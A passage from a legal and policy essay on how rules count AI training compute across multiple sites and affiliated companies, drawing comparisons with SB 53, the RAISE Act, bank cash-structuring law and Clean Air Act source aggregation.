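California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The European text mentions only floating-point arithmetic, so the Californian wording leaves less room for argument about a training run that uses integers. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

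The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
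| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Not mentioned |

In both states, the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing. Because intent counts, a developer that has begun training cannot wait until it crosses the threshold to start complying.

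The definition works well when one company uses many sites, but less well when several companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company continues the training with another 6 × 10^25. The model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but SB 53 counts the computing that "the person" has used, and each company has used only half. California's attorney general could reply that the total expressly includes the original run, so the second company must count the first company's share. A court might well agree. The companies would answer that the Legislature knew how to add related companies together, since it did so for revenue in the same list of definitions, but did not do so for computation.

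New York's RAISE Act is stronger on this point because it defines "person", a term that SB 53's list of definitions leaves out. The definition includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies that pass a model between them under a common plan easily fit that description, and together they have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the act doesn't define "acting in concert". A cloud company that rents chips to a developer is probably just selling a service, but one that also helps design the run and shares in the profits would be harder to classify.

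### Adding up affiliates

Both states place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", and they add companies together when defining that term. SB 53 defines one as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", either "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The RAISE Act repeats this wording. An earlier version identified large developers by a computation test, which the amendment replaced with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

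The result determines how much California requires of a developer. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

Because the affiliate wording counts the parent's revenue, a company earning $2 billion a year cannot avoid the heavier duties by setting up a subsidiary with no revenue to train the model. This holds however many holding companies stand between the two, and the state does not have to prove why the parent set up the subsidiary. The wording has no effect on a start-up that raises billions from investors but sells little, unless one of the investors controls it.

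Neither act defines control, but the phrase they use closely follows a definition in US securities regulations, where control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means. On that reading, a 45% shareholder might control a company whose other shares are widely scattered, while a 55% shareholder that has signed away the right to appoint the directors might not. Merger law has had to develop more detailed tests of control.

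New York will have some records of who owns large developers. A privately held developer must disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. The threshold is 50% for a publicly traded developer. Developers don't have to list the companies they own in whole or part, including any subsidiary or joint venture that owns some of their chips.

Versions of SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, contained an anti-avoidance clause. Under this clause, courts would disregard the legal separateness of related companies and hold them jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The clause would have helped against a developer that put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with no money. But it covered only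 liability after a violation, not which companies had to comply beforehand, and it required evidence of purpose. An affiliate rule needs no such evidence, though it also applies to companies that set up subsidiaries for ordinary reasons.

### The three sites under these laws

Suppose the developer in the three-site example trains one model for 30 days, with 30% of the chips' capacity going to useful work. Each site performs about 6.1 × 10^25 operations, for a total of about 1.8 × 10^26.

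If the developer sells the model in Europe, it is the provider, and the run passes the European threshold after about 39 hours. The joint venture that owns Site B and the cloud company that owns Site C do not affect the calculation. Splitting the run would not have kept it under the threshold even if the rule counted each site separately, because each site performs more than 10^25 operations.

No single site reaches 10^26 operations, but California's SB 53 counts the computing that the developer used to train the model at all three sites. The developer is therefore a frontier developer, even though it rents one site and owns less than half of another.

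Whether the developer counts as a *large* one may depend on the joint venture. Say the developer had revenue of $300 million last year and the joint venture had $250 million. If the developer controls the joint venture, their combined revenue of $550 million exceeds the threshold. If not, only the developer's own $300 million counts. The cloud company's revenue is excluded in either case, because renting chips to a customer does not normally give either side control of the other. The combined figure is less certain if the joint venture earned its $250 million by renting Site B to the developer. Consolidated accounts would normally cancel out a payment between companies in the same group, but the statute refers to "gross revenues" and does not specify whether to cancel such payments.

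These laws solve the legal part of the splitting problem for a single developer, because the three sites produce one total. They do less to help anyone outside the company check that total, since the owners of Sites B and C each see only their own part. The California Legislature seems to have anticipated this difficulty. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must aim to recommend definitions that parties other than the developer can verify, simpler tests, and tests that a developer can apply before training starts. A more complete count of computation, like the European one, would serve those aims poorly, since outsiders can hardly see how much discarded synthetic data a developer generated.

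### A fixed ownership percentage

A legislature could avoid arguments about whether one company controls another by setting a percentage of ownership. US export controls are a recent example. Exporters generally need a licence to supply controlled goods to parties on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List. The law firm Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that these restrictions historically did not cover a company merely because a listed party owned it. A listed company could therefore buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

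In September 2025 the Bureau changed this with its Affiliates Rule. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), the rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, "individually or in aggregate", by listed parties. If one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 20%, the business is covered, even if the two owners have never cooperated. The Bureau modelled the rule on the US Treasury's long-standing rule for economic sanctions.

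The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau suspended it for all countries from 10 November 2025, following an agreement between the United States and China. The suspension was to last a year, after which the rule would return unless the Bureau acted again, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the restrictions again apply only to listed parties and addresses.

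With a fixed ownership percentage, companies can easily tell whether the rule covers them, provided they know who the owners are. A company that wants to stay outside the rule can also work out how much it can own. The developer's 45% stake in the joint venture at Site B would fall below a 50% threshold even if the developer appointed every manager there. A 40% threshold would cover Site B, but it would also cover many investors with no say over how a company uses its chips.

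Hidden ownership is a more serious problem. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and from 2020 US rules restricted foreign factories that use American technology from making advanced chips for it. Huawei still obtained dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by having shell companies place the orders. A 50% rule would have made it unlawful to supply an unlisted shell that Huawei owned, but TSMC could have applied it only if it knew who owned the shell. The rule would not have covered a shell in which Huawei held no shares, even if Huawei had an understanding with its owners.

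The purchases came to light after analysts took apart a Huawei processor and found a TSMC die inside, but a regulator cannot tell from a finished model which machines trained it or who owned them. An ownership rule for computing would need a separate way to find out who directs each company. The Bureau does not rely on ownership alone either. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data to exporters, notes that enforcement against front companies and diverted goods has continued during the suspension.

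### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a company's own characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research, should decide whether it has legal duties. Those duties would cover everything the company does at the frontier, including how it protects its secrets and vets its staff. Ball had earlier warned in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that splitting would undermine compute thresholds.

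Their case against computation thresholds is largely about definitions. They ask whether a developer should count the computing used to generate synthetic data, and whether computing repeated after a failed run should count twice. If a model keeps learning after release, they ask whether all its later use counts as training. The European Commission published guidelines eleven days after their paper that answered the first question, but SB 53 leaves it open. This lends some support to their prediction that jurisdictions would count computing differently and that developers would have an incentive to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

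They also doubt that total training computation is a good measure of a model's capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, although it was almost certainly trained with far less than 10^26 operations. A system might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them near a threshold. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and legislators can follow it more easily.

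Their sample statute covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They acknowledge that a developer could create several companies and divide the spending so that none exceeds $1 billion. Splitting a company may take only legal paperwork, which would make it easier than splitting a cluster.

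Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other fields of law already deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company's debts. Bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking law has tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such techniques to work even better for AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt to evade the law would be conspicuous.

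That argument is convincing for a developer that suddenly splits itself into five companies with the same address, but less so for a joint venture with a real partner or a long contract with a cloud company, since both are common in the industry and have good commercial reasons. Several of these doctrines also depend on a court reviewing events afterwards, while a duty to report has to be clear in advance. The sample statute would be stronger with an express rule on affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably not object, since they offer its wording only as an illustration and refer elsewhere to related entities acting in concert. SB 53, which became law less than three months after their paper, combines the two approaches. It uses computation to identify frontier developers and the revenue of the whole corporate group to determine which of them have the heavier duties.

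A spending test would treat the three sites differently from an ownership test. Site C, which the developer does not own, becomes the easiest to count because the rent is the developer's own spending. The joint venture's purchases for Site B would count only if the law added affiliates and the developer controlled the joint venture. For Site A, the result could depend on the accounting method, which the sample statute does not specify. Site A's 40,000 H100s cost about $1.25 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. If the developer counts the whole purchase when it pays, Site A alone puts it over the $1 billion threshold that year. If it spreads the cost over five years, as companies often do with equipment, it counts about $250 million a year.

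## Bank reporting: adding up cash transactions and punishing deliberate splitting

Cash is even easier to split than a company, and American bank regulation has dealt with split cash for about forty years. Banks add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, whatever the customer's reasons. Federal law also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is lawful.

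### The daily sum

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone they were acting for. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the system. Police and tax investigators can search them. Financial institutions filed about 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

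The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. In 1987, to stop people from splitting transactions, it began requiring banks to add them together. The current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they bring the day's cash in, or cash out, to more than $10,000.

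Banks total deposits and withdrawals separately, so a customer who pays in $6,000 and takes out $6,000 does not trigger a report. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count as if they arrived on the next business day. A restaurant that drops $4,000 into the night safe on Friday, Saturday and Sunday is treated as depositing $12,000 on Monday.

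The words "by or on behalf of" provide two ways to connect transactions, through the person who carries them out or through the person who benefits. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. The money belongs to two parties, but a bank that knows the same person made both deposits must report $11,000.

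The rule has two main limits. A bank adds up only the transactions it handles and knows to be connected, so it does not have to find out what the customer did at another bank. The total also resets each business day, and the customer's purpose does not affect it.

### The offence of structuring

In 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure transactions, which means splitting them to avoid a required report. Some federal courts had refused to convict customers who split their own deposits, because the law placed the duty to report on the bank. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*) applies to the customer directly. It forbids anyone to cause, or try to cause, a bank to fail to file a required report "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, the maximum sentence is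 five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The offence of structuring can involve any amount of cash, any number of banks and any number of days, according to the definition quoted in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators. The customer can act alone or with others, and the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

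Suppose a shop owner has $18,000 in cash from lawful sales, on which she pays all her taxes.

| What she does with the $18,000 | Does a bank have to report it? | Has she committed the offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits it all at once | Yes | No |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows both deposits are hers | Only if she split it to avoid a report |
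| Deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday at one bank | No | Only if she split it to avoid a report |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on the same day | No | Only if she split it to avoid a report |

If she uses two branches to avoid a report, she commits the offence even if the bank files one anyway, because a failed attempt counts. The Monday and Tuesday deposits would look the same on her bank statement whether or not they were legal. They are lawful if, for example, her insurance covers only $10,000 in the shop overnight and she goes to the bank every evening, but they are a crime if she held back half the money because a cashier had mentioned the report.

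Banks also have to watch for structuring. If a bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are designed to evade the reporting rules, it must file a suspicious activity report. This rule covers some cases the daily sum misses, since a bank can notice a pattern over weeks. But the bank has to judge the customer's purpose, usually from little more than the amounts and dates.

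### Businesses with the same owner

When one person owns several companies, a bank has to decide whether to add their cash transactions together. FinCEN considered this question in a ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), about three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines and had the same main owner. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and its employees withdrew cash throughout the day. If one business's account ran short, the cash it needed came from the other accounts. One account also paid the staff of all three businesses.

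FinCEN told the bank to add the withdrawals together because the shared money and payroll showed that Smith did not run the businesses separately. His ownership alone would not have been enough.

In 2012 FinCEN turned this reasoning into general guidance. A bank should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. The bank can drop this presumption if, for example, the businesses have the same employees and address, one company's account is repeatedly used to pay another's expenses, or business accounts are repeatedly used to pay the owner's personal bills. The guidance has no points system, and no single fact is decisive in every case.

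The bank decides this using information it obtains in the ordinary course of business. If it concludes that the companies are independent, it should keep their transactions separate. Otherwise it should add them together from then on. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. An employee of A deposits $6,000, and an employee of B deposits $5,000 the same day. The bank should file one report for $11,000 that lists both companies.

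This presumption is the opposite of the affiliate rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which count companies together whenever they are under common control. Under FinCEN's guidance, common ownership only gives the bank a reason to look at how the businesses operate. That protects an owner with two unrelated shops. It also lets a careful owner keep two companies' cash from being added together by giving each its own staff, premises and accounts, although doing this to evade a report could still be structuring.

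Banks have found aggregation difficult to apply. Some filers told GAO that the requirements were sometimes unclear, and some police agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated people were not useful. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the rules, and FinCEN agreed.

### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered whether a person could commit the offence without knowing that structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf had lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf learned that the banks also had to report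 large cash transactions, so he bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and had tried to evade it, but did not have to prove he knew that splitting the money was a crime. The jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

The Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four. Section 5324 prohibited structuring for the purpose of evading a report, but the criminal penalty came from another section, which applied to a person "willfully violating" the law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that "willfully" would add nothing if it required only a purpose to evade, because the prohibition already required that purpose. Lower courts had also read the word to require knowledge of a legal duty when they applied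 it to other reporting offences. The majority therefore held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew his conduct was unlawful.

Ginsburg also answered the argument that anyone who structures cash must realise it is wrong. She wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the chance of a tax audit. Others might make small deposits because they feared that reports would attract burglars or wanted to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

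Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, relied on the general principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thought the purpose requirement already protected innocent people, since nobody can try to evade a reporting requirement without knowing it exists. Ratzlaf had told the casino he wanted no written report and had then gone from bank to bank to avoid one, which Blackmun thought was the conduct Congress had passed the law to punish.

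Congress sided with the dissent eight months later. It gave section 5324 its own criminal penalty without the word "willfully", so the penalty now applies to "whoever violates this section". Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Someone who believes that splitting deposits is a lawful way to avoid paperwork can therefore go to prison for it. Ginsburg's business owner would be guilty under the amended law if she split her deposits to keep reports from the tax authorities.

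### Seizures from lawful businesses

Most of the public controversy was about civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property connected with an offence without convicting or even charging the owner. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, used it against businesses that repeatedly made deposits below $10,000.

Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. In 2013 the IRS seized about $33,000 from her bank account. She said that her mother had advised her to keep deposits below $10,000 to save the bank paperwork, and that she had not known about the reporting requirement. If so, she was not trying to evade it and had committed no offence. The government never charged her, and it dropped its claim to the money in December 2014.

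In 2012, the government seized about $63,000 from Randy and Karen Sowers, Maryland dairy farmers who took a lot of cash at farmers' markets. They gave up $29,500 to settle the case, and the government returned it four years later. Such settlements tempted small businesses because contesting a forfeiture could cost more than the amount at stake.

In October 2014, the month the *New York Times* reported Hinders's case, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring except in exceptional circumstances. In 2017, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a review of the earlier seizures. In a sample of 278 investigations, it found that the money came from lawful sources in 91%. The government had taken $17.1 million in 231 lawful-source cases. Those affected included restaurants, jewellers, petrol stations and scrap-metal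 dealers.

The sample covered investigations that led to seizures, so it cannot show what share of all structuring involves lawful money. The findings about procedure matter more for judging the offence. The offence requires a purpose to evade reporting, but agents usually seized the money before interviewing the owners, and the interview was often the first chance to ask about that purpose. Some owners gave plausible explanations that agents did not properly investigate. The inspector general attributed the focus on lawful businesses partly to the Justice Department, which had encouraged "quick hits", seizures that were easier to complete than long investigations of drug trafficking or money laundering.

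In 2019 Congress wrote limits on seizures into law with the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or if someone structured it to conceal another crime. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days, and an owner who asks for a court hearing is generally entitled to one within another 30 days. But the act did not change the offence, so prosecutors can still charge someone who splits lawful money to evade a report.

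FinCEN's 2025 guidance clarifies that banks do not have to file a suspicious activity report just because transactions are at or near $10,000. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the rules. The guidance does not change the law, but it should discourage banks from reporting customers merely for making deposits slightly below the threshold.

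### The government's case for the offence

The government's best argument for punishing deliberate splitting is that the daily total is easy to stay under. Without a penalty, a drug dealer with $90,000 could deposit $9,000 at each of ten banks, or at one bank on each of ten days, and no bank would file a currency transaction report. Adding up transactions over longer periods and across banks would catch more of these deposits, but banks would have to share far more information about ordinary customers.

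One reason to include lawful money is that a bank clerk can't tell where cash came from, and the reports are supposed to help investigators find out. If the offence applied only to criminal proceeds, prosecutors would have to prove the underlying crime first, which is often what the reports were meant to help them do. FinCEN adds that structuring may itself be a sign of other illegal activity. The inspector general's figures don't disprove this, but they show how often agents were misled when they acted on structuring without further evidence.

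Some evidence suggests that the reports are useful. In fiscal 2025, the IRS found currency transaction reports associated with the main subjects of nearly 67% of its criminal investigations. But a business that handles a lot of cash will have reports on file whether or not it has done anything wrong, so the association doesn't show that the reports helped. About 12% of the investigations began with filings under the bank reporting laws, which also include suspicious activity reports.

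GAO's figures are less encouraging. From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to access only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed in those years. Both sets of figures can be right, since investigators may use a few reports heavily and never open the rest. The low figure weakens the case for collecting so many reports, but it does not show that people should be allowed to evade the ones the law requires.

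### The threshold in 2025 and 2026

Inflation has greatly widened the scope of both the reporting rule and the structuring offence. GAO calculated that the $10,000 threshold of 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation, and that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A rule originally aimed at very large cash transactions now applies to a restaurant depositing its cash from a good week. More lawful businesses therefore make deposits close to the threshold, and their ordinary deposits can look like structuring.

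The general threshold is still $10,000 in late 2026, though Congress and the Treasury have discussed raising it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025) would raise it to $30,000, adjust it for inflation every five years, and require the Treasury to review how banks aggregate transactions. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade association for community banks. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that a Senate bill introduced in October 2025 would set the same threshold.

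FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on increases that would take into account how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). A customer's new bank might then have to report a cash transaction that their old bank would not have to report.

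FinCEN has lowered the threshold for a small group of money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters. These businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). With the lower threshold, someone has to split cash into much smaller amounts to avoid a report, but businesses also file many more reports about ordinary customers.

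### The three sites under bank rules

Suppose the registration law in the three-site example added up computing capacity the way the bank rules add up cash transactions. Each site on its own is below the threshold.

Under the daily sum, the result depends on who adds up the capacity. If each site's owner reports as a bank does, the developer, the joint venture and the cloud company are separate institutions that each count only their own site, and none reaches the threshold, as with the shop owner's deposits at two different banks on the same day. If one company owned all three sites, they would be like branches of one bank, and their combined capacity would require registration. The same would be true if the law placed the duty on the developer, which knows that all three sites operate on its behalf. The 900 kilometres to Site C and the speed of the connection would make no difference.

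Adding up capacity over one day works here because the three sites run at the same time. If the developer used Site A in January, Site B in February and Site C in March, no day's total would exceed one site's capacity. A daily sum would also be useless for a threshold on the total computation in a training run. At 30% utilisation, the three sites together perform about 6 × 10^24 operations a day, so a count that restarted each day would never reach 10^26.

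Under FinCEN's presumption, the developer and the joint venture would initially count as separate because they are separately incorporated. The developer's 45% stake would not rebut the presumption, since even full ownership is not enough by itself. The sites are 3 km apart, so they don't share an address. An official would have to look at how the companies operate. The case for adding their compute together would be strong if the developer's engineers ran both sites and the developer regularly paid the joint venture's electricity bills. It would be weaker if the joint venture had its own staff and charged the developer a market price.

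This presumption matters most if the joint venture claims that the work at Site B is its own. If everyone agrees that the work is for the developer, the words "on behalf of" connect Site B to Site A even if the two companies are independent. The same applies to Site C. The cloud company and the developer have no common owner, and an ordinary rental contract would not suggest that they are one business, but the chips there are still used for the developer's work.

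The purpose test does not depend on ownership, distance or the number of days. The developer would have committed the offence if it divided its chips to avoid registration, however many companies owned the sites. If it used three sites because it could not get enough power at Site A, it would have committed no offence, even though the combined capacity is more than twice the threshold. The fact that each site is about a fifth below the threshold would not be enough to show which purpose the developer had. Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, an amount close to the reporting threshold is not enough even to require a suspicious activity report.

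Internal records would be better evidence. A memo recommending 40,000 chips per site because 51,000 would trigger registration would support a prosecution, while a utility's refusal to supply more power would support the developer. Both documents might exist if the developer started looking for other sites because of the power shortage and then chose their sizes to stay under the threshold. Section 5324 doesn't specify whether "the purpose of evading" must be the only purpose, so a compute law that copied its wording would leave that question to the courts.

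## Air pollution permits: when several facilities count as one source

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, is a closer model for a rule about computing clusters than bank rules are, because it adds up equipment rather than transactions. A factory can have dozens of chimneys, and one company can own several factories near each other, so officials have to decide which chimneys to count together. Companies and regulators have argued about this since the 1970s, and they now also argue about the gas turbines and fuel cells that power AI data centres.

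### Why companies want their facilities counted separately

The Act places its heaviest permit duties on "major" sources of pollution. The New Source Review programme requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source or makes a change that significantly increases an existing one's emissions. The Title V programme requires a major source to have an operating permit that sets out its emission limits and monitoring duties. The general Title V threshold is 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Where the air meets federal standards, the New Source Review threshold is 250 tons a year for most kinds of facility and 100 tons for certain listed kinds.

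A company that crosses the New Source Review threshold must use the best available technology to control its emissions. The law firm Williams Mullen points out that a facility below the threshold can cross it merely because officials add a neighbour's emissions, and that the controls can be expensive. Bumpers and Williams write in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on EPA Oil and Gas Source Aggregation* that permit requirements often determine whether a project in the gas industry is feasible.

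The thresholds apply to what a facility could emit in a year, so whether it exceeds them depends on how many hours officials assume it will run. For an emergency generator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends assuming 500 hours, about 6% of the year, according to its web page for developers, *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*. A company can also stay below a threshold by accepting a binding limit on its emissions, and the page links to guidance on doing so legally.

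A plant can legally accept a limit of 249 tons to avoid needing a permit, whereas splitting deposits to avoid a bank report is a crime. The difference makes sense because the emissions limit keeps pollution down. Dividing a 500-ton plant into two 250-ton halves on paper does not reduce pollution, so EPA needs an aggregation rule for that case.

### Three conditions for one source

EPA's regulations treat polluting activities as a single source if they meet three conditions:

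- they belong to the same industrial grouping, which means that their codes in a government list of industries begin with the same two digits;
- they are on contiguous or adjacent properties;
- the same person controls them, or they are under common control.

Activities that fail any one condition count separately, as under the 2023 executive order's definition of a cluster.

The conditions go back to *Alabama Power v. Costle*, a 1979 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court said EPA could regulate an entire plant as one unit, but had to define that unit clearly, using considerations such as proximity and ownership. EPA concluded that its definition should approximate a "common sense notion of a plant". It decided that proximity and ownership alone would group too many activities that people ordinarily consider separate, so it looked for a third condition.

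EPA considered using functional interrelationship, meaning whether one activity depends on another, but rejected it in 1980 because it would have drawn officials into "numerous, fine-grained analyses", and chose the industry codes instead. EPA set no maximum distance between adjacent properties. Idsal's *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (2019), a memorandum from the acting head of EPA's air office, cites only one limit from that time: a source should not include activities many miles apart, such as those along a pipeline.

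### Summit Petroleum and the meaning of "adjacent"

EPA officials soon brought functional interrelationship back through the word "adjacent". When a state or company asked whether two sites were adjacent, they looked at how the sites worked together as well as how far apart they were. Judge Suhrheinrich's opinion in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012) lists many of their letters, including these:

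| Year | Facilities | Distance | Relationship | EPA's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Two facilities | 1.8 miles | Pipeline; neither makes products independently | One source |
| 1981 | Two car plants | 1 mile | Dedicated railway | One source |
| 1996 | A brewery and a land farm | 6 miles | Land farm integral to the brewery | One source |
| 1997 | A pump station and production works | 21.5 miles | Channel carrying raw materials | One source |
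| 1999 | A mine and its plant | 35–40 miles | Pipeline | Distance alone does not separate them |
| 1999 | Two bulk gas terminals | 0.9 miles | None | Separate sources |

Summit Petroleum challenged this practice. It owned a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. About a hundred wells, spread over 43 square miles, supplied the plant through underground pipelines that Summit also owned. The nearest well was 500 feet from the plant and the farthest eight miles. Summit did not own the land in between, and no two sites shared a boundary.

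The plant could emit just under 100 tons of pollution a year, the threshold for a Title V permit. Adding the sulphur dioxide from any one well took the total over that threshold. Everyone agreed that the wells and the plant had the same owner and belonged to the same industry, so the case depended on whether they were adjacent.

EPA said the wells, the plant and the flares that burned off waste gas were one source because they worked together to produce a single product. Its lawyers argued that whether two properties are close depends on the purpose. A mile is close for someone driving between them, they wrote, but not for someone throwing a softball from one to the other.

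The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, ruled against EPA by two votes to one. Judge Suhrheinrich accepted that scale matters, since two states can be adjacent on a national map just as two houses can be adjacent on a street. But he held that the reason for asking whether two places are adjacent cannot change how far apart they are. He noted that dictionaries define "adjacent" by physical nearness and that EPA had considered and rejected a functional test in 1980. In his view, EPA's use of the test for thirty years anyway did not make it lawful. He added that Summit's case had taken nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls, the kind of burden EPA had wanted to avoid. The court sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the wells were physically close enough.

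In her dissent, Judge Karen Nelson Moore wrote that EPA had never ignored distance. Because the word "adjacent" sets no specific distance, the agency had used the relationship between sites to decide whether they were close enough. She did not think Summit's case required fine-grained analysis, since every well fed one plant through a dedicated pipe. Looking at distance alone could require more than a hundred separate decisions, one for each well. Above all, she warned that the ruling would let the industry "gerrymander its way out" of regulation by spacing out its wells or leaving the land between them to other owners.

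Moore's warning applies more strongly to computing than to gas. A driller has to put its wells where the gas is, so scattered wells are poor evidence of evasion, but an AI developer has far more choice about where to put its chips. The majority's position also has some force for computing. The American Petroleum Institute told the court that pipelines connect nearly every facility in the industry, so a functional test had no obvious limit. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on AI clusters had a similar flaw.

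### A quarter of a mile, or simply nearby

At first, EPA followed the *Summit* ruling only in the Sixth Circuit's states and kept the functional test elsewhere. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down that arrangement because EPA's own regulations required it to treat the whole country consistently.

EPA then wrote a separate rule for oil and gas. Its *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2015) proposed two options, and in 2016 the agency settled on a distance of a quarter of a mile, about 400 metres. Sites within that distance are adjacent if they also share equipment. Most of Summit's wells would fall outside the limit. But the nearest well was 500 feet from the plant, and counting just one well with the plant was enough to make it a major source, so Summit might still have needed a permit if that well and the plant shared equipment.

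For every other industry, EPA told officials in the 2019 memorandum to consider only physical nearness when deciding whether properties are adjacent. Nearby properties can be adjacent without touching, but the memorandum doesn't specify a distance. Idsal wrote that this reading fits the text of the regulations and EPA's original intention. The memorandum does not bind states that run their own approved permit programmes, so they can still take a pipeline or a shared production line into account.

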